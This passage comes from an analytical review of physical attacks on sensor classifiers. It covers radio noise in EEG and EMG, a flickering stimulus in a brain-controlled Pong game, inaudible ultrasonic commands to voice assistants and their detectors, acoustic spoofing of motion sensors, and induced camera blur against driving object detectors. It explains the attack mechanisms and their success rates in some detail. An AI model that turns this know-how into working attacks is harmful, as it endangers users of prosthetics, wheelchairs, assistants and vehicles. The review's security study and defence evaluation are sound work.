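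No single band of noise defeated every classifier. Beta noise ruined logistic regression but barely affected the nearest-neighbour method, and alpha noise had nearly opposite effects on the neural network and the support vector machine. An attacker who knows nothing about the classifier would have to guess which band to use. Theta was the best guess here because it lowered every classifier's accuracy by at least 30 percentage points. Hossen and colleagues add that noise in a brain-wave band is harder to spot than a tone, which appears as a sharp peak in the spectrum, and harder to remove, because the classifier relies on the same frequencies.

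These figures come from a simulation that used physically recorded interference. They show how fragile the classifiers are once a disturbance roughly as large as the brain signal reaches them. Because the researchers chose the strength of the interference, the figures cannot show how strong a transmitter would need to be to have this effect on a patient.

Research on radio attacks against EEG has advanced little since 2023. In their July 2026 review, Bagley and colleagues still use *Brain-Hack* as their example of injection at the electrodes, and they say that neurosecurity lags well behind the devices. They expect the skull to give implants some protection, but external equipment connected to an implant remains exposed. Headsets that measure blood flow with light have no electrode leads to pick up radio waves. Bagley and colleagues know of no forgery attack on these headsets, but they attribute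 this to the systems being new.

### Muscle signals and the value of knowing the model

Muscles also produce voltages at the skin. A recording of them, an electromyogram (EMG), can control a prosthetic hand or let someone control a computer with gestures. Most of the energy in muscle signals lies between 50 and 150 Hz. The signals measure millivolts, 100 to 1,000 times the voltage of an EEG. Xie (2025), in *Radio Adversarial Attacks on EMG-Based Gesture Recognition Networks*, argues that overpowering them with *Brain-Hack*'s method would therefore take 10,000 to a million times as much power (40 to 60 decibels more).

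That estimate looks too high. It assumes that power grows with the square of voltage, which holds when an amplifier's output is proportional to its input. But an amplifier that demodulates by squaring produces a voltage proportional to the power of the radio wave, so a signal 100 to 1,000 times larger would take 100 to 1,000 times the power, an extra 20 to 30 decibels. This is still a serious obstacle for an attacker with portable equipment, and Xie got around it by using knowledge of the classifier.

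The target was EMGNet, a neural network that recognises seven gestures from an armband with eight electrodes. Xie's white-box attack starts from a recording $x$ of a gesture $y$ and improves a small disturbance $\delta$ in repeated steps:

$$\delta_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{\epsilon}\Big(\delta_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x+\delta_k),\,y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $f$ is the network, and the loss $L$ is large when the network's answer is wrong. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether raising each number in the recording would increase the loss. Every step moves each number by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss, and clipping keeps the total change to each number within $\pm\epsilon$.

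Like the waveforms computed against ECG classifiers, the disturbance has to work whatever its timing. Xie therefore averages the gradient over the whole window of 52 samples, about a quarter of a second. This removes the timing and leaves a measure of how much each frequency matters to the network. The attacker can transmit the resulting mixture of tones continuously. Xie also averages over the eight electrodes, because the radio wave affects them all similarly.

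The next table compares the attack with two others that do not use the network's parameters, all from one metre and at the same power.

| Signal transmitted | Gestures recognised correctly | Attacker's chosen gesture recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8% | not applicable |
| Random noise | 75.2% | 1.1% |
| Fixed signal in the style of *Brain-Hack* | 71.2% | 5.4% |
| Signal computed from the network's gradients | 58.3% | 25.2% |

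Knowing the network helped less than one might expect when the attacker only wanted to cause errors. Random noise lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points, more than half the 39.5-point drop caused by the computed signal. At ten times the power, noise lowered accuracy to 63.0 percent, close to the computed signal's result at the original power. Knowledge of the model mattered more when the attacker wanted to produce a chosen gesture. The computed signal then succeeded nearly five times as often as the fixed one, but it still failed three times out of four. At three metres and the original power, accuracy returned to 86.4 percent.

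The paper's figures call for some caution because they are inconsistent in several places. It reports the same accuracy, 58.3 percent, for two different power settings. It describes the disturbance as 1 to 10 percent of the muscle signal's amplitude, but its measured ratios of 10 to 20 decibels correspond to about 10 to 32 percent. It also finds no statistically significant difference between random noise and no attack, which is hard to reconcile with a drop of 22.6 points and a standard deviation below 2. The ranking of the three attacks is plausible, but the exact gaps between them may be unreliable.

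Xie concedes that assuming full access to the network overstates the threat and suggests studying attackers who know less. Such attackers might succeed with a transfer attack, since researchers have found that attacks on one EEG network often work on another.

### A flicker that acts through the user's brain

An attacker can also change the brain activity itself instead of tampering with the electronics that measure it. The survey *Security in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2019) listed misleading stimuli among the feasible attacks on EEG. In *Adversarial Stimuli* (2022), Upadhayay and Behzadan tried a simple misleading stimulus on seven people, aged 23 to 31, who played the video game Pong by imagining movements.

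The players wore a consumer headset with 14 electrodes. Each player first trained the headset's software to recognise two thoughts. Imagining a throw with the right hand moved an object up, and imagining a kick with the right leg moved it down. The researchers continued only once the player could steer a cube up and down on instruction.

The players then did two tasks, each in a normal version and an attack version. In the warm-up, the ball stood still and the player had 15 seconds to move the paddle in a given direction, with a maximum score of 12. In the full game, the player scored a point for each ball the paddle hit, and the game ended after more than five misses or after three minutes. In the attack versions, the paddle and the ball flickered at 20 Hz, at random intervals.

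With the flicker, the average score fell from 17.14 to 8 in the full game and from 6.29 to 3.71 in the warm-up (the paper prints 3.17, but the individual scores average 3.71). Every player did worse in both tasks.

The attack requires no knowledge of the classifier. In the experiment, however, the attacker controlled the game's display, which goes beyond strict signal injection. Upadhayay and Behzadan suggest that a flickering lamp, which would need no access to the software, could have the same effect, but they did not test one.

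Shielding the headset or its wires cannot stop this attack, because the disturbance enters through the eyes and changes the brain activity itself, which the electrodes then measure correctly. Checking the user's mental state for signs of interference would also be difficult. Bagley and colleagues know of no well-validated quantitative method for detecting anomalies in cognition, and they note that EEG signals change anyway with time of day, medication and how well the electrodes make contact. A user whose wheelchair responds badly might mistake the attack for normal day-to-day variation.

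### Why a filter at 20 Hz would not help

The obvious remedy is a notch filter, which removes a narrow range of frequencies. If the flicker had only added a 20 Hz rhythm from the visual part of the brain, a notch filter at 20 Hz would have removed it, along with part of the beta band.

Upadhayay and Behzadan looked for that rhythm in the warm-up recordings but found no rise in power at 20 Hz or at its multiples, 40 and 60 Hz. The headset has two electrodes over the visual part of the brain, so it could have picked up a strong response. The response may have been too weak, since only two small objects flickered, and only some of the time.

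The alpha and beta rhythms weakened instead, alpha most of all. The mu rhythm also weakened, which the researchers think may have contributed to the lower scores. In terms of the earlier example, the resting power may have fallen from 100 towards 70, leaving less room for it to fall further when the player imagined a throw. A filter can only remove parts of a signal, so it could not restore a rhythm that the brain was producing more weakly.

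This explanation is only a possibility. A weaker mu rhythm is also the normal sign that someone is imagining a movement, so the players may have been trying harder because the paddle was not moving as they intended. The averages cannot show whether the weaker rhythms caused the bad scores or resulted from them.

### Distraction as a rival explanation

A flickering ball is distracting, and it may also be hard to see. Upadhayay and Behzadan considered divided attention and found little support for it, because the ratio of beta to alpha power, their measure of attention, rose with the flicker. But a higher ratio would only show that the players were paying more attention to something. It does not distinguish attention to the imagined throw from attention to the flicker, which would be distraction.

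The experiment had no control condition to settle the question. The researchers could have changed the paddle's colour at the same random moments, or played sounds, and checked whether scores fell as much. They could also have had people play the flickering game with an ordinary joystick. If joystick players lost as many points, the flicker's effect would have no special connection with brain signals. Scores also fell in the warm-up, where the ball did not move and players had no need to track it, which is some evidence against the simplest version of this objection.

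The paper also does not report the order in which people played the two versions. If the normal version always came first, tiredness could explain part of the loss.

A flickering lamp may disrupt a user's control of a wheelchair by weakening the mu rhythm or simply by annoying the user. The difference matters little to the user but a good deal to an engineer, who might counter the first effect by retraining the classifier on recordings made under flicker but could do little about the second by changing the classifier.

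### Whether stress made the flicker more harmful

Upadhayay and Behzadan also conclude that the flicker does more harm under stress, meaning the time pressure of the full game. They define an error rate for each player,

$$E = \frac{S_n - S_a}{S_n},$$

where $S_n$ is the score in the normal version and $S_a$ the score under attack. They then compare the two tasks with a paired t-test, which divides the average difference within players by its uncertainty. They report a $t$ of 6.04 in size, far beyond the critical value of 1.943.

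The printed error rates do not all follow the definition, which divides the loss by the player's own normal score. Player 1 scored 7 in the normal warm-up and 5 under attack, so the rate should be 2 divided by 7, or 0.29. The paper gives 0.16, which matches 2 divided by 12, the maximum score. All the other warm-up rates fit the same pattern, but the full-game rates follow the definition. Dividing by 12 makes the warm-up losses look much smaller than they were. The table below applies the definition to both tasks.

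| Player | Warm-up, normal | Warm-up, flicker | Loss | Full game, normal | Full game, flicker | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 0.29 | 15 | 8 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.40 | 16 | 6 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 0.40 | 14 | 10 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 0.43 | 24 | 7 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 7 | 4 | 0.43 | 17 | 9 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 25 | 11 | 0.56 |
| 7 | 7 | 4 | 0.43 | 9 | 5 | 0.44 |
| Mean | 6.29 | 3.71 | 0.41 | 17.14 | 8.00 | 0.51 |

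On this common basis, the average loss is about 0.41 in the warm-up and 0.51 in the full game. The paired $t$ drops to about 1.90, just below the critical value of 1.943. Six of the seven players still lost a larger share in the full game, so the data slightly favour the researchers' claim, but the difference is not significant by their own test.

The error does not affect the main finding, because the tests comparing the normal and flickering versions use the raw scores. These tests give a $t$ of 12.7 for the warm-up and 4.9 for the full game, and readers can recompute both from the table. The paper's headline probability of 0.0003 is less reliable because it pools the two tasks and so counts each person twice. A cruder check is enough to support the finding. If the flicker made no difference and each player were equally likely to do better or worse, the chance of all seven doing worse in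 a given task would be 1 in 128.

The full game's scoring rules raise a further doubt about stress. Because the game ends on the sixth miss, a player who misses more often also gets fewer balls to hit. If a player hits each ball with probability $h$, the expected score before the sixth miss is

$$\frac{6h}{1-h}.$$

A score of 17.14 corresponds to hitting 74 percent of balls and a score of 8 to hitting 57 percent, so a drop of 17 percentage points cuts the score by more than half. In the warm-up, where everyone gets the same number of attempts, the success rate fell by 21 points, from 52 to 31 percent. The flicker may therefore have done slightly more harm per attempt in the warm-up, which had no time pressure. The hit rates calculated from the scores assume that every game ended on misses. Some of the best players may have reached the three-minute limit first, in which case their true hit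 rate was higher and the flicker reduced it by more than estimated. Checking this would require the number of misses in each game, but the paper gives only the scores.

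## Ultrasound that microphones record as speech

An attacker already knows the valid inputs to a voice assistant because they are ordinary spoken phrases, whereas forging a brain signal requires finding out which rhythm stands for which command. The classifier is a speech recogniser, which sorts sound into words, and the assistant carries out the command they form. The owner would hear anyone in the room speak a command, but ultrasound lets an attacker deliver the same phrase inaudibly.

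### How the microphone recovers the words

The microphone in most phones and smart speakers works much like the accelerometer in the fall detector, with a thin membrane instead of a mass on springs. Its designers intended it for sound below 20 kHz, but ultrasound also moves the membrane.

The attacker takes a recorded or synthetic voice command $v(t)$ and uses it to vary the strength of an ultrasonic carrier. Inside the microphone, the small squared term that demodulates radio signals works on sound too. Its slow part is

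$$\frac{A_2}{2}\left(1 + 2v(t) + v^2(t)\right),$$

where $A_2$ sets the strength of the squared term. The 1 is a constant offset and carries no sound. The term $2v(t)$ is the attacker's speech, now at ordinary speech frequencies. The last term is a weaker distortion, which matters later because a defender can look for it.

The recovered speech is distorted. *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) compared recordings of the word "Hey" using mel-cepstral distortion, which measures how much two recordings differ in the features that speech recognisers commonly use. The distortion was 3.1 when the word was played through an ordinary loudspeaker and 7.6 when it was sent by ultrasound. Values below 8 are usually acceptable for speech recognition, so the ultrasound version was just within the usable range.

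In this attack, the recogniser correctly transcribes the spoken command it receives, so a more accurate classifier would probably help the attacker, as with a copied heartbeat. *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbation* presents a different attack, VRIFLE. Its ultrasound carries a disturbance designed to change how the recogniser transcribes the user's speech, so it does depend on a flaw in the recogniser.

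### What the DolphinAttack team tested

Zhang and colleagues tested their attack on 16 device models and seven speech recognisers, including Siri, Google Now, Alexa and Cortana. The injected commands started phone and video calls, opened a website, switched on airplane mode and told an Amazon Echo to open the back door. The team counted a command as successful only if the recogniser got every word right.

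The table gives the greatest distances for ten of the devices. For the command column, a person had already switched the assistant on. For the wake-phrase column, the attack had to switch it on with a phrase such as "Hey Siri".

| Device | Command accepted | Wake phrase accepted |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4s | 175 cm | 110 cm |
| Amazon Echo | 165 cm | 165 cm |
| Apple Watch | 111 cm | 164 cm |
| Nexus 7 tablet | 88 cm | 87 cm |
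| ThinkPad T440p laptop | 58 cm | 8 cm |
| Galaxy S6 edge | 36 cm | 56 cm |
| iPhone SE | 30 cm | 25 cm |
| Huawei Honor 7 | 13 cm | 14 cm |
| Audi Q3 (car) | 10 cm | not applicable |
| iPhone 6 Plus | never | 2 cm |

The paper's text says the commands worked on all the tested hardware, but its results show a failure on the iPhone 6 Plus.

The hardware mattered more than the recogniser. Every Apple device in the table ran Siri, but the attack's range varied from nothing to 175 cm. Two iPhones of the same model gave similar results, so an attacker could buy the same model as the victim's phone and prepare on that. The team found the best carrier for each device by measuring how strongly a test tone came through, which takes no knowledge of the recogniser. They did use the recogniser's answers to measure how strongly the speech had to vary the carrier, so that step depended on the recogniser,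 although the command itself needed no tuning to it.

Some assistants respond only to their owner's voice, which should stop a stranger from activating them. In one test, researchers trained Siri on one synthetic voice and tried 89 others, and 35 of them activated it. Once active, Siri accepted the command in all 89 voices. The owner's voice was also synthetic, so the 39 percent activation rate may not apply to a human owner.

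Background noise interfered more with the attack. An Apple Watch carried out "Turn on airplane mode" every time in office noise, 80 percent of the time in café noise and 30 percent of the time in street noise. The shorter "Hey Siri" worked 90 percent of the time in street noise.

### The car

The Audi test is the reason to treat inaudible commands as a safety matter as well as a nuisance, but it is weak evidence of danger on the road. The car accepted a navigation command, in Chinese, from 10 cm away, but only after someone had switched on the voice system by hand. An attacker that close to the microphone would have to be sitting in the car or have hidden a transmitter there.

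Zhang and colleagues report that drivers of cars at the time could use voice commands for navigation, entertainment, climate control and phone calls. An attacker could therefore send a driver the wrong way or distract them at a bad moment, but could not steer or brake. The harm depends on which functions the carmaker puts under voice control. If a later car accepts spoken commands that change how it drives, an attacker could use the same microphone weakness to give those commands.

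### Why longer range used to give the attacker away

The strength of the recovered speech grows with the square of the ultrasound's strength, so it fades quickly with distance, and an attacker further away has to transmit at much higher power. But loudspeakers are nonlinear too, so at high power they demodulate the signal themselves and people nearby hear the command.

Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Inaudible Voice Commands*, describe audible leakage from the loudspeaker as the limit on the range of the 2017 attacks. *DolphinAttack* reached an Echo from about five feet. Song and Mittal (2017), in a paper with the same main title, reached ten feet, but their attack became partly audible. Roy and colleagues overcame the limit by splitting the speech by frequency among many small loudspeakers. Each one leaked only a faint, low sound, and they chose the split so that the total leakage stayed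 below the threshold of human hearing. The microphone still received the whole signal and reconstructed the command.

This version activated an Echo half the time from 24 feet (7.3 metres) and reached phones at up to 30 feet. It worked from outside a house with open windows but failed when the doors and windows were closed. Roy and colleagues thought a stronger transmitter might get through but did not try one.

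These distances are for devices from 2017 and 2018, so they don't show how far an attack would reach against an assistant sold now. Newer research, including *MetaGuardian*, *SUAD* and a portable attack, all from 2025, still assumes that microphones have the same weakness, a nonlinear response to sound.

### Where a filter would have to sit

Each of these devices already has a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, but the filter comes after the amplifier. By then the amplifier has demodulated the command into the frequency range of speech, so the filter lets it through. Lowering the cutoff enough to block the command would also remove the owner's voice.

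A filter placed before the nonlinear part of the microphone would weaken the command while it is still ultrasound. Because the amplitude of the recovered speech is proportional to the square of the ultrasound's amplitude, cutting the ultrasound to a tenth of its amplitude would cut the speech to a hundredth. The attacker would then need 100 times the power to make up the loss.

Such a filter is difficult to place. An electrical filter between the membrane and the amplifier protects the amplifier, but Zhang and colleagues found demodulated tones in the output of the microphone itself, and Roy and colleagues count diaphragms among the nonlinear parts. To be safe, the filter has to sit in front of the membrane and act on the sound. *MetaGuardian* (2025) proposes using an acoustic metamaterial, a structure whose shape determines how sound passes through it. The paper notes that modifying commercial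 microphones and adding external filters both have practical problems. Zhang and colleagues cite the iPhone 6 Plus as an example of a microphone that resists the attack well, which suggests that an ordinary product can come close to immunity.

### The trace that squaring leaves

If the command has already reached the software, a defender can still look for the $v^2(t)$ term. Take one frequency $f$ in a voice and let its loudness $a(t)$ change slowly, as it does from syllable to syllable. Squaring $v(t) = a(t)\cos 2\pi f t$ gives

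$$v^2(t) = \frac{a^2(t)}{2} + \frac{a^2(t)}{2}\cos 4\pi f t .$$

The part at twice the frequency falls among the other speech frequencies and is hard to pick out. The other part rises and falls slowly with the square of the loudness, mostly at frequencies below 50 Hz, where a human voice has almost no energy. If $a$ doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, the amplitude of the wanted speech $2v$ doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, while the slow part quadruples from 0.02 to 0.08.

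A voice contains a fundamental frequency, which sets its pitch, and many harmonics at multiples of it. These get louder and quieter more or less together, and each adds a trace to the same low-frequency band. The microphone weakens the sum of these traces, but it is still strong enough to measure.

Roy and colleagues built a detector on this, called LipRead. They first tried measuring only the energy below 50 Hz, but fans, air conditioners and wind also produce energy there, and a quiet attack produces little. LipRead therefore combines three measurements:

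- the power below 50 Hz;
- the correlation over time between the power in the lowest 20 Hz or so and the power of the voice's fundamental frequency, since a fan does not get louder whenever the speaker does;
- the ratio between the highest and lowest peaks of the recording, because $v^2(t)$ is never negative and pushes the waveform upwards.

LipRead treats these three measurements as the coordinates of a point for each recording, and an ellipsoid separates genuine speech from attacks. The researchers fixed that boundary once, so LipRead does not have to learn each owner's voice.

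The researchers recorded five hours of people speaking commands and seven hours of ultrasonic attacks. When the attacker did not try to hide the attack, LipRead's precision (the share of its alarms that were real attacks) was 98 percent and its recall (the share of attacks it caught) was 99 percent. The paper gives slightly different figures elsewhere, such as 97 and 98 percent for all attacks together. Loud household noise caused some false alarms but hardly any missed attacks.

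LipRead's precision would be lower in a home, because more than half of the test recordings were attacks. If the figures reflect that mixture, LipRead rejected about 3 percent of genuine commands. A household that gives 20 commands a day would have one rejected roughly every two days, and nearly every alarm would be false. That is tolerable when the commands play music, but less so when they control a device that someone depends on.

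LipRead was still a large improvement on the detector in *DolphinAttack*, which looked for differences in the 500 to 1,000 Hz range, among other features. Zhang and colleagues trained that detector on ten recordings of "Hey Siri" and tested it on 14 more, and it classified all 14 correctly. A detector that was wrong one time in six would have an 8 percent chance of getting the same result.

### Attackers who try to remove the trace

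Roy and colleagues assumed an adaptive attacker, who knows how LipRead works. Such an attacker could try to cancel the trace at the microphone by playing its opposite, $-v^2(t)$, as ordinary low-frequency sound. This sound would have to reach the microphone with the right strength and timing, but low-frequency sound and ultrasound travel differently through a room, and the attacker cannot measure either path from a distance.

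Adding noise below 50 Hz is easier. It weakens the correlation with the voice but raises the power in that band, which LipRead also measures. The researchers made 4,000 attempts to get both values low at once, 3,500 with random noise and 500 with more carefully designed distortions, and compared them with 450 genuine words. Most attempts failed, but some came too close to genuine speech, so the team added the peak ratio to separate them. In a later test with four kinds of injected noise, LipRead's accuracy stayed above 99 percent.

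That result covers only the tricks the researchers thought of. They concede that they have no proof, because they could not model speech and room noise well enough to write one. The attacker designs the waveform before it enters the microphone, and so partly controls the size and shape of the trace.

Later work suggests that LipRead is a weaker defence than it first appeared. In *EarArray*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2021) found that the lopsided peaks, one of the three features LipRead measures, appeared on a Galaxy S6 Edge+ but not on an iPhone 4S or an iPhone SE. They also report that He, Bian and colleagues (2019), in *Canceling Inaudible Voice Commands Against Voice Control Systems*, had shown how to conceal all three features. *EarArray* presents a rival defence and gives no figures for how often a concealed attack succeeds. Even without concealment, the difference between phones is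 a serious problem for LipRead, because it uses the same decision boundary for every device.

Not all newer attacks leave fewer traces in the recording. *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (2025) describes equipment designed to be easier to carry and hide, but its equation for the received signal still contains the squared speech, so LipRead would have a trace to detect. *VRIFLE* may be harder for LipRead to detect. Roy and colleagues designed LipRead for voices, which have a fundamental frequency and harmonics, and say that it does not cover ultrasonic attacks in general. A disturbance that alters the user's own words need not have the structure of a voice, so the low band might not follow any pitch that LipRead can track.

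### Comparing several microphones

*EarArray* compares how strongly the sound reaches each microphone, instead of looking for distortion inside the microphone. A 500 Hz sound has a wavelength of about 70 cm and bends easily around a smart speaker 10 cm wide, so microphones on all sides receive it at similar strength. Ultrasound has a wavelength under 2 cm, so the device blocks much of it from reaching the microphones at the back. Air also absorbs ultrasound faster than audible sound. Each microphone demodulates the ultrasound that reaches it, so the recovered speech is strong on one side of the device and weak on the other.

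The team could not read the separate microphone channels of commercial products, so they built a cylinder the size of a smart speaker, with one microphone on top and four around the side. A simple classifier compared the power and spectra of the five signals. It detected inaudible commands with 99 percent accuracy and worked at distances up to three metres. A phone-sized prototype with three microphones was more than 96.8 percent accurate.

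Roy and colleagues had already tried comparing loudness between microphones and given it up. They reasoned that two attackers on opposite sides of a house could send the same signal at once. When the researchers pointed two ultrasound beams at a device from opposite directions, the loudness difference shrank to that of normal speech. *EarArray* tested this trick with both sources at the same distance, and its detector missed one attack in seven. Hiding the source behind an obstacle or placing the device near a wall had almost no effect on detection.

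Needing two sources in the right places makes the attack much harder, and a defence that misses one such attack in seven is better than none. It is less certain that the defence would work well on existing products. The smart speakers that the paper lists have all their microphones on the top surface, where the body of the device casts less of an acoustic shadow between them. The 99 percent figure comes from a different layout, which a manufacturer could adopt in a new model.

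The same comparison might also catch speech injected by laser. The attacker shines light into the microphone's opening and varies its brightness with the speech, which moves the membrane by heating. The brightness already varies at the frequencies of speech, so the microphone does not have to square the signal, and LipRead would probably find no trace. But a narrow beam reaches only one microphone while the others record silence. Zhang, Ji and colleagues expect *EarArray* to detect this but report no test. An opaque film in front of the membrane would be simpler, since it blocks a straight beam of light.

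### Cancelling the ultrasound

A detector can only make the voice assistant ignore a recording, so an attacker who keeps transmitting could leave the owner without voice control. Cancellation would remove the false command from the recording and keep the microphone usable.

In 2017, Zhang and colleagues proposed a circuit to remove the injected speech from the recording. Placed ahead of the low-pass filter, where the ultrasound is still present, it would detect a carrier that varies like speech, demodulate it, and subtract the result from the recording. Normal speech should survive, because stray ultrasound in a room is unrelated to what people are saying. They did not build the circuit. It would have to match the strength of the unwanted copy closely, since any remainder is still intelligible speech, only quieter. Roy and colleagues note that a device with an extra ultrasonic microphone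 could detect the attack without any of LipRead's analysis, so a manufacturer willing to change the hardware has an easier option than subtraction.

He and colleagues had the device transmit ultrasound of its own. According to *EarArray*, this "guard" signal detects the attack and can also neutralise it at the microphone. But the device must transmit all the time, which may bother pets and, the paper warns, cause headaches, nausea or hearing loss in people. The paper does not say at what sound level, so the size of that risk is unclear.

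*SUAD* (2025) presents an attack that sends ultrasound through solid material and a defence that transmits a disturbance on an ultrasonic carrier to spoil the attacker's command. The disturbance has to work even though the defender doesn't know when the attack will begin or which carrier it will use. It must also spoil only ultrasonic commands, because a jamming signal that the microphone constantly demodulated would also mask the owner's voice.

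## Sound that disturbs motion sensors and stabilised cameras

Sound can make a device register movement while it lies still, because it pushes on the tiny mass inside an accelerometer much as it does on a microphone's membrane. The false readings can also affect classifiers that take no motion data, because many cameras use motion sensors to cancel out shaking. If a camera corrects for shaking that never happened, it takes a blurred picture, which an object detector may then misread.

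### How sound becomes a false movement

When an accelerometer speeds up, its springs have to drag the mass along, so they stretch. For a mass $m$, a spring stiffness $k$ and a displacement $d$, the acceleration is

$$a = -\frac{k\,d}{m}.$$

The circuit measures $d$ and converts it to $a$, whatever pushed the mass. In 2017, Trippel, Weisse and colleagues, in *WALNUT*, shook an accelerometer on a vibrating platform while playing a tone at it. The reading was the sum of the two effects:

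$$\hat s(t) = s(t) + A\cos(2\pi F t + \phi).$$

Here $s(t)$ is the real acceleration, $F$ is the tone's frequency, $A$ is the size of the false acceleration, and the phase $\phi$ is the point in the cycle where the vibration starts. $A$ is large only if $F$ is close to the natural frequency of the mass, because resonance then builds up the motion.

A gyroscope measures rotation with a mass that a circuit keeps vibrating. When the device turns, the Coriolis force pushes the mass sideways, and this movement indicates how fast the device is turning. Sound near the mass's natural frequency can cause the same movement in a gyroscope that is standing still.

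In both sensors, the mass vibrates far too fast to be mistaken for the movement of a person or a vehicle, but aliasing can make the sampled signal change slowly or even stay constant. When the mass vibrates at an exact multiple of the sampling rate, such as 1,000 Hz in the fall detector, every sample measures it at the same point of its swing, so the false part of each reading is the same number, $A\cos\phi$. The attacker does not know when the converter takes its samples, so they cannot predict this number, which could be anything from $+A$ to $-A$, including zero.

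The number also changes as the converter's clock drifts. In the fall detector, a clock 0.03 percent fast would turn a false push in one direction into an equal push in the other within about 1.7 seconds. In *Injected and Delivered* (2018), Tu, Lin and colleagues attribute the small number of attacks that had controlled sensors inside real products to neglect of practical factors, including this drift.

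### What WALNUT found in 20 accelerometers

Trippel and colleagues tested two copies each of 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers. In a soundproof chamber, they put a loudspeaker 10 cm from the bare sensor and played a range of frequencies, one at a time, at close to full volume. Both copies of each model behaved the same way, so an attacker could prepare an attack using a purchased copy.

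Fifteen models (75 percent) were vulnerable to what the team calls output biasing. Their filters let part of the vibration through to the converter, and an attacker can choose a frequency that turns it into a steady false reading. Thirteen models (65 percent) were vulnerable to output control. Their amplifiers clip the vibration unevenly, which leaves a constant offset, and an attacker can vary this offset over time by changing the sound's loudness. Eleven models had both flaws, and three, all automotive sensors from one manufacturer, had neither.

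Biasing and output control can both produce a reading of the attacker's choice, which the team demonstrated by making graphs of the readings spell out "WALNUT". How long biasing worked depended on the converter's timing. It lasted only one or two seconds on sensors with irregular converters and tens of seconds on sensors with precise ones. Output control worked indefinitely, because the offset is present whenever the converter takes a sample.

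The researchers then attacked two consumer products. They played a plain tone at a Fitbit One fitness tracker for about 40 minutes, and it counted 2,100 steps. This comes close to a model-agnostic attack, since they needed the sensor's resonant frequency but no knowledge of how the tracker recognises a step. In the second test, they attacked a phone app that steered a toy car according to the phone's tilt. They controlled the car by playing a prepared music file through the phone's own speaker, which disturbed its accelerometer and made the car drive forwards, stop and reverse. For this attack, they had to know which tilt the app translated into which command.

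Neither product is safety-critical. The tested sensor models included one typically used in pacemakers and several for cars, but the team tested no pacemaker or real car. The housing can also greatly change how much sound affects a sensor. The same accelerometer model showed a false acceleration of up to 1.9 times gravity on its own, 2 times gravity inside one phone and only 0.4 times gravity inside another.

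In an earlier and more dangerous example, Son and colleagues made a drone uncontrollable in 2015 with powerful sound at the resonant frequency of its gyroscope, according to *Sensor Security* (Barua and Al Faruque, 2022). A drone uses its gyroscope to stay level, so an attacker can bring it down without producing a particular false reading. This is a disrupting attack, and the drift that limits biasing attacks does little to prevent it.

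### From false motion to a blurred picture

Image stabilisers may shift the lens or image sensor, move the whole camera on a motorised mount, or correct the picture in software. Many measure the shaking with accelerometers and gyroscopes. In *Poltergeist* (2021), Ji, Cheng and colleagues used sound to falsify these sensors' readings, which made a stabiliser compensate for movement that was not there. They also worked out what kind of blur each false reading should cause.

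For a false acceleration $a$ parallel to the image, the length of the blur is

$$L = \frac{f}{u}\cdot\frac{aT^2}{2},$$

where $T$ is the exposure time, $f$ the focal length and $u$ the distance to the object. The factor $aT^2/2$ is how far something moves from rest in the time $T$, and $f/u$ scales that distance down to the size of the image. A false rotation at rate $\omega$ around the camera's line of sight turns the picture by the angle $\omega T$.

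These formulas suggest that gyroscopes matter much more than accelerometers. During an exposure of a thirtieth of a second, a false acceleration as strong as gravity would shift an object ten metres away by 5.4 mm, or about half a pixel if each metre at that distance spans 100 pixels. A false rotation of half a radian per second, which the team produced in a phone's gyroscope, would turn the picture by almost one degree and move a point 500 pixels from the centre by about eight pixels. Acceleration could cause more blur if the stabiliser added it up over a longer time, but the formula does not include this.

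### Simulated and physical results

Ji and colleagues tried to hide objects, create fake ones, and change the labels of existing ones. In the simulations, they computed the blur for 200 images from each of two driving datasets and tested five object detectors, including one from Baidu's Apollo driving software.

In the physical tests, they mounted a phone in a moving car, with the loudspeaker about 10 cm away. They recorded 12 five-second videos and ran one detector, Faster R-CNN, on them. The phone stood in for a car's camera and did not affect the driving. The next table compares the success rates.

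| Goal | Simulation, broad goal, average | Simulation, one chosen class, Faster R-CNN | Physical test, one chosen class, Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide an object | 100% | not applicable | 98.3% |
| Create an object | 87.9% | 38–41% | 43.7% |
| Change a label | 95.1% | 21–31% | 43.1% |

The broad goals are easier to meet. For example, a created object counted as a success if it belonged to any of six classes that matter for driving, such as people, cars and stop signs. In the physical tests, the researchers chose one class per scene, such as a truck on a city street, so the difference between 87.9 percent and 43.7 percent doesn't show that half the effect disappears outside the simulation. The physical attack did at least as well as the simulated one against the same kind of goal, perhaps because the researchers chose goals that suited each scene.

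The physical rates are still based on little data. They are percentages of video frames, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Each of the three averages comes from only four videos, and the results for changing a label ranged from 15.0 to 81.4 percent.

Ji and colleagues could use a stronger signal to produce the same gyroscope reading from 1.1 metres away. They did not test a camera built into a self-driving vehicle, and they write that it is unclear which products are at risk. *Adversarial Computer Vision via Acoustic Manipulation of Camera Sensors* (Cheng, Ji and colleagues, 2024) extended the evaluation to two lane-detection programs.

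### How much Poltergeist needed to know about the detector

Ji and colleagues call the detector a black box because they did not use its architecture, parameters or gradients. They did use its answers, however. For every object that it finds, a detector gives a class and confidence scores. To hide an object, the team looked for the false motion that minimises

$$w_1\,S_B\,S_C + w_2\,\lVert\Delta\rVert .$$

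$S_B$ is the detector's confidence that a box contains an object, and $S_C$ is its confidence in the object's class. The detector reports the object only if their product exceeds a threshold. $\Delta$ is the change to the picture, and the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ balance success against the amount of blur. The search used Bayesian optimisation. It tried a blur, recorded the scores, updated an estimate of how they depend on the false motion, and used that estimate to choose the next blur.

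This is a query attack by the definitions used here, and it is hard to carry out in practice. In the physical tests, the team took a clear picture of the scene and computed the best false motion for that picture on a remote server before switching on the sound. They also assumed that the attacker knows which model of camera is used and can study an identical one.

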